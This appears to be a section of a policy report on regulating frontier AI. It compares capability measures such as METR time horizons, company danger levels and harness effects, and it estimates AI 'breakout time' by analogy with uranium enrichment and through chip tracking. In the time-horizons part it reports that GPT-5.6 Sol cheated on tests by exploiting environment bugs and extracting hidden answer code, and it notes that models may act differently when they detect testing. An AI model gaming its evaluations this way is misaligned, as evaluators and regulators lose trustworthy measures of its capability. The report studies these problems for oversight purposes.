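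Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept them here because the alternative is to keep lowering the compute limit. At a threefold yearly gain, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable.

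## Measured capability and autonomy as dividing quantities

A limit on training compute has to fall every year because developers find methods that produce the same capability with less compute. A limit on capability would not have to fall for this reason. If a model can break into well-defended computer networks, its owner can do the same damage whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP to train it or 10^23. Capability also describes the finished product, as the enrichment level does for uranium.

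Capability and autonomy are difficult to measure. Researchers and companies have tried timing the tasks a system can complete, defining danger levels for particular harms, and grading how independently a system acts.

### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For example,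 times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates.

The AI system attempts each task several times. METR (2026) then fits a curve to its results on about 230 tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent. With natural logarithms, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.8, the system has an 81 percent chance of success on a two-hour task and a 14 percent chance on a 120-hour one.

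A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the system would usually work alone for much less time than that. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who knew the project would often be quicker.

The time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes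 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Uranium enrichment has no comparable range in which separative work rises but difficulty hardly does.

### The measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

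| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The curve can locate the horizon only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, and METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the newest models still failed few of its tasks. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

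The uncertainty was large even without a dispute about cheating. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate a forecaster needs, but it is a problem for a regulator with a fixed limit. Under a 16-hour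 limit, a model measured at 11.3 hours might really be at 5, well below the limit, or at 26, well above it.

### From test tasks to real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform work or endanger people. He objects that the sample of human testers is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no interaction with other people and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs.

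Companies' own records suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those ranges gives a horizon of a little over two hours, compared with 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks, even when cheating is counted as failure. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

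Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that the METR chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. That seems right for research, where much of the work is deciding what to try. It is less convincing for computer attacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. This makes computer attacks closer to METR's tidy tasks than most office work is.

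METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they need human judges, and two judges might score the same work differently.

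A higher overall score also doesn't mean a model is better at everything. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, its analyst Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A limit on the overall score, if meant to prevent malicious software, could therefore restrict GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.1, the stronger model at software engineering.

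### Danger levels

AI companies have tried to avoid that problem by defining separate levels for each kind of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model is High if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage.

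These definitions describe the harm itself, which is an advantage over training compute and the time horizon. But terms such as "significant help" and "well-defended" have no unit, so the company has to judge whether a model has reached the level from test scores, expert opinion and sometimes trials comparing people working with and without the model. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

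OpenAI's November 2026 ratings show how much classifying a model's capabilities depends on judgment. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that scores on the biological tests for High had fallen slightly, while scores on the tests for Critical had risen a little overall. He doubted that either model deserved Critical in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". Uranium enrichment can be measured directly, so classifying even a sample close to the 20 percent line would not require this kind of judgment.

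Outsiders also depend on the companies for evidence. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

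Readers could not check this themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that company policy determines what access groups like METR get. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR reports that its conclusions did not change. Unlike IAEA inspectors, the AI evaluators in these arrangements have no legal right to make independent measurements, though governments could create one.

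### The software around the model

Some of the disagreement about scores comes from the software used to run a model, not from secrecy. A model's weights do nothing until this software, which developers call a harness or scaffold, supplies information, stores notes, provides tools and carries out the resulting instructions. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model does.

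ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and to compress long histories.

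| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

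OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 percent. News reports, including TNW's, set that figure beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

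A safety regulator should probably care more about the higher score, since an attacker would use the best harness available. But even that score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later write a better harness. Tests can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but can't rule out one that an untried harness would bring out.

The same weights can also serve as a tool or as an agent. In a chat window, a model might explain how to fix a faulty server, and a person decides whether to follow the advice. If a programmer connects the model to the server and runs it in a loop, it can run commands, check the results and try again until the fault is gone. Safeguards can vary too, even when the weights are the same. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which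 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for verified organisations.

An AI model's capability in practice depends on the whole system, including the harness, the tools, the permissions and the computing power available for each answer. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, by contrast, stays at that level no matter who has it, and raising the level takes an enrichment plant. An inspector who had only a model file could not tell whether its owner was running a chatbot or an agent, and the owner could switch between the two in an afternoon.

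### Autonomy and goal-directedness

Some proposals would regulate autonomy directly. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence, rather than the usual artificial general intelligence. He thinks a system strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence is much easier to control than one strong in all three. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent at predicting protein structures, but it does nothing else and doesn't set its own tasks. He proposes stricter regulation for systems that are strong in more of these properties.

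This explains why a narrow scientific model and a general-purpose agent deserve different treatment, even if their training took the same compute. But "strong" needs a definition, and experts disagree even when they have the same results. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that after Astra's launch, the research firm Forrester classed it as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient.

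Published scales of autonomy describe the roles of the person and the system. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, grades the system's role from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability.

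An auditor could check such a level fairly easily when a company runs the service on its own computers. If the system has to wait for a person's approval before it sends money or changes a file, the user is at least an approver. A rule requiring that approval would restrict an activity, as the ban on reprocessing did in Iran. But reprocessing needs heavily shielded plants, whereas anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can delete an approval step.

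Researchers have proposed formal measures of autonomy based on a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that all options are equally likely. Suppose that a system repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which serves the goal. It scores 1 bit if it always picks that option, 0.28 bits if it does so 80 percent of the time, and zero if it does so 50 percent of the time.

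The measure is exact, but it depends on which goals and choices the analyst considers. A system that always picks the right option out of four scores 2 bits, so the score rises with the number of options as well as with the system's persistence. The measure also has no natural threshold above which a system becomes dangerous. A chess program might score very highly and pose no threat, because the danger depends on which goal a system pursues and what it can affect.

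Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested models on parts of a task, then compared their performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most models fell short. The results were fairly consistent across tasks and only moderately sensitive to encouragement in the instructions, which suggests that a model's tendency to pursue an assigned goal comes partly from the model itself and not just from the harness. Someone could still give a highly goal-directed model a harmful goal or a harmless one.

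### Deciding with imprecise measures

Defenders of capability limits can reply that a rough measure of capability is better than an exact measure of training compute. GPT-4 used more training compute than DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 would score higher on almost any mathematics test.

Rough measures also work well when a model is far from the line. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes, nearly a fivefold range. It still judged the model a low-risk improvement because nothing in that range suggested that it could automate AI research or spread without human control. METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

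When a model's capability is close to the dividing line, its developer can still choose which mistake to risk. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI could make this decision without an exact measurement. Rating Astra too high would have temporarily kept a useful tool from some legitimate security researchers, whereas rating it too low might have meant selling criminals a tool for breaking into hospitals and power grids.

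This is a good argument for using capability levels to trigger precautions, but a weaker one for a ban that rival companies or governments would have to accept from one another. OpenAI applied its own definition to its own model, and a competitor could read similar evidence more leniently. A capability test also happens only after the weights exist and someone could steal them.

Even a well-chosen capability line does not keep the number of dangerous systems small. The Critical level for cybersecurity did not change between September and November, but by November it covered GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI sells at a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

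## Whether AI can have a breakout time

In AI, breakout time would be the time an actor that had stayed within permitted limits would need to produce a prohibited system. A model could be harmless in itself and still leave its owner only weeks away from a dangerous one.

### Existing definitions and estimates

Few writers have applied the term "breakout time" to AI. Scher and colleagues use it in an objection to their own draft agreement. The agreement leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that openly broke it might build superintelligence quickly, "leaving little time for others to thwart them". If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues give no breakout time for the agreement as drafted.

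*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most explicit definition, modeled on the Iran agreement. The author would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build AI that improves itself without human help or can carry out biological attacks. The target is that long because a breakout time estimated at three years might really be one, the minimum the author thinks slow institutions need to respond. The author also expects self-improving AI within one to two years at the current pace, so meeting the target would require destroying the weights of the strongest existing models.

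Research on verifying AI agreements is mostly about how inspectors could detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) both cover this.

Two works estimate how long a cheater would need to break out. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower.

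| Source | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No AI chips or chip industry | Infrastructure for superintelligence | Possibly a decade or more |
| *AI breakout time* | Strongest permitted model | Self-improving AI, or AI able to carry out biological attacks | 2 to 3 years (a target) |
| *Introducing Plan A* | A hidden 1.5% of chips | Runaway self-improvement and a decisive strategic advantage | More than a decade |
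| Gan | A programme six months behind | The paused leader's level | 12 months, falling to 5.7 after two years |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because each has a different start and end point. Estimates of Iran's breakout time also varied with the assumed uranium stockpile and centrifuges, but nearly everyone agreed that the end point was enough uranium for one weapon.

### The formula

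For a single training run, the calculation resembles the one for uranium:

breakout time = (compute needed − compute already embodied in available models) ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

The table assumes that each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100, and reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice. It also assumes that the model is trained from scratch, and it leaves out set-up time.

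| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

At the 30 percent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, every time would be a third longer. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten them.

A cap on the size of single training runs does little by itself to lengthen breakout time. Suppose the law forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP but doesn't limit hardware. A company with 100,000 chips can obey by using them to run existing models for its customers. If it then decides to break the law, it can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days without buying more hardware. Under a limit of 16 chips, the most Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, the same run would take nearly five centuries.

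The cap on training runs limits the work stored in permitted models, but that matters less than it did for uranium. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade, while a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has had only 1 percent of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run.

Even the 16-chip limit protects only against actors outside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres keep running under inspection, and a state that expelled the inspectors from one with 100,000 chips would again have a breakout time of 29 days. To lengthen that time, an agreement would have to limit the total number of chips in each country or give the other parties a way to disable them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building chips so that large clusters can be shut down remotely or automatically, but acknowledge that not all such hardware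 changes are ready.

An actor without a large data centre also has to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives a construction time of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A state with 100,000 chips in storage might therefore need five months to reach 10^26 FLOP, with only one month spent on training. Set-up could take up most of a hidden AI project's breakout time, whereas it usually added a few weeks to estimates for Iran.

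All these results depend on the compute needed staying fixed. If it falls threefold a year, the actor with 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting 5.7 years before starting. By then, a system that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.8 × 10^23, and the 16 chips could train it in 11 months. The total is 6.6 years instead of 495. This assumes that other people keep improving the methods and that the actor learns about the improvements, so a hardware limit delays the actor by decades only if research slows too.

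### Trained models as a stock

Further training builds on the computation already used to train a model, just as further enrichment builds on the work already done to enrich uranium. Someone who obtained a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would already have nine-tenths of the computation for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and 100,000 chips could do the rest in three days.

The subtraction is much less exact for training compute than for separative work. Further training may not build well on what an older model learned, in which case subtracting all of that model's compute underestimates how much more is needed. Distillation can also pass on much of a strong model's skill with little compute, and then the subtraction overestimates how much more is needed.

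Building a bomb uses up uranium, and stealing uranium leaves its owner with less, but copying a model leaves the original intact. If a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone in the world gets access to them at once. Nobody can then recall the model, whereas Iran could have diluted or exported its surplus uranium in 2019. *AI breakout time* puts the best published models only six to eight months behind the best private ones, so destroying the private weights could set everyone back by no more than that.

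If a thief steals a model that is already above the prohibited level, the breakout time is zero, and the thief needs only enough chips to run it. The thief can also run as many copies as those chips support, without the wait a state faces between its first bomb and its second.

*AI breakout time* argues that AI also differs from uranium because AI models help researchers build their successors. It predicts that the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will go faster than the fifth before it, and says that each pound of uranium, by contrast, takes the same work. This overstates the contrast, because enriching uranium from 20 to 90 percent takes only about a tenth of the total work. But a formula gives the exact saving for uranium, and nobody has one for how much a given model will speed up AI research.

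| Term | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
| Work already stored | Enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh | Models, which their holders can copy without limit |
| Capacity | Centrifuges × SWU a year | Chips × speed × utilisation |
| Set-up time | Usually weeks | Little at a working data centre, months at a new one |
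| Result | Material for one weapon | A model that can run in many copies |

Outsiders have a good chance of measuring only the capacity, and their estimate of it depends on finding the chips.

### What inspectors could see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' job into keeping monitored data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think the first two would remain feasible as dangerous systems came to need less compute. Finding hidden chips would fail first, because a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building.

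A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that size. A site with a tenth of that capacity can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of power.

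There is little evidence on how small a data centre must be before satellites stop being useful for finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open study, in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites in that study weren't concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. By the formula, such a site could complete a 10^26 run in one to ten months.

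AI chips are easier to trace through sales records than by satellite. Epoch AI, a research group, has located the data centres that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 78 percent of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners. If one actor had them all working, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days.

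*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres. Inspectors could begin by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their own location, which inspectors could check by timing how long a signal takes to return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also borrows a method from the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the design of nuclear plants. Inspectors at data centres would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

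Developers can also spread one training run over many small sites. For example, 100 containers with 100 chips each, connected so slowly that utilisation falls from 40 to 20 percent, would together do 10^24 FLOP in six days and 10^26 in about 19 months. No container would look unusual from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of each chip's custody could still expose such a project. Custody records work best for chips made after the agreement starts, so chips that went missing earlier are harder to trace.

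Inspectors would be able to see much more at companies that cooperate. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to messages, code and records of how the chips are used. The inspectors could detect a forbidden run within days, but only at companies that had let them in.

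### Whether there would be time to respond

As with uranium, breakout time has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a breakout and respond to it. On Heinonen's schedule for an open Iranian breakout, detection and formal action by the IAEA's Board could take three to four weeks. At that pace, governments would have about a week, at most, to stop a 29-day training run.

Gan's model covers a slower case, in which the follower secretly continues its research while the leader is paused. The follower advances through its own work and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, it catches up after

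T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the initial speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research. When u is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The 12-month catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips. If the follower starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and some of the most important come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. But the equations confirm the cause of the decline, since the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause if the number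 of chips stopped growing. This is another reason to limit hardware as well as training.

In the model, deterring a breakout is also easier than preventing one. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months is just enough to make cheating unattractive, but if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same equations, reducing its chance of success to 5 percent would require inspectors to find a secret programme in four months on average instead of 31, at several times the cost either country would accept. A government that fears extinction would probably want the stricter standard, and might accept a higher cost than the model assumes.

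Catching up might not be decisive, either. In Gan's example, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Iran would have had material for a weapon at the end of its breakout time, but a country that briefly has the better AI model might not be able to do anything with it.

### Scarce chips and better software

Optimists about an AI breakout time point to the chip industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML builds only about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards, and could halt production if tracking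 failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now. In this respect AI is easier to control than enrichment, since Iran learned to make its own centrifuges.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000. Those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in ten days and about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, 400 times as much, in ten years. The decade estimate therefore only makes sense for a project that needs far more than 10^26 FLOP. Breakout times of ten days and ten years could both be correct for the same hidden chips, because the time depends on what a dangerous system requires, and that can't be determined by measuring the chips.

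The main objection is that better software could reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous system. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once university-grade hardware is enough, an agreement between distrustful states becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It therefore proposes finishing the work the pause is meant to allow within a decade or two. Belfield's proposals rely on the concentrated chip supply, and he accepts that large algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would weaken the case for them.

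*AI breakout time* proposes lowering the permitted level of capability after each leaked improvement and, if necessary, destroying the models above it. This would restore the breakout time in theory, but governments would have to keep taking useful systems away from people who had broken no rule, and they could not take back models that were already public.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* judges the open collapse of an agreement to be a more serious and more underrated risk than secret projects, and calls for preparations that would make chips easier to control after a collapse. This ranking seems right for breakout time, because a government that leaves openly can use its largest data centres at once, while one that cheats can use only what it can hide.

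Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could rely on deterrence instead of an agreement. They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Because each state would know this, they argue, none could expect such a bid to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

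Deterrence works only if rivals can notice a project and attack before it finishes. It doesn't require an agreed line or an exact breakout time, which helps because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes. Noticing and attacking in time is plausible for a site that draws 100 megawatts and takes months to build, but much less so for 100 containers or a model that someone has already copied. The threat also becomes less stable as breakout time shrinks. If a working data centre could always produce a prohibited system in about a month, the owner's rivals may strike on suspicion, and the owner has a reason to finish before they do.
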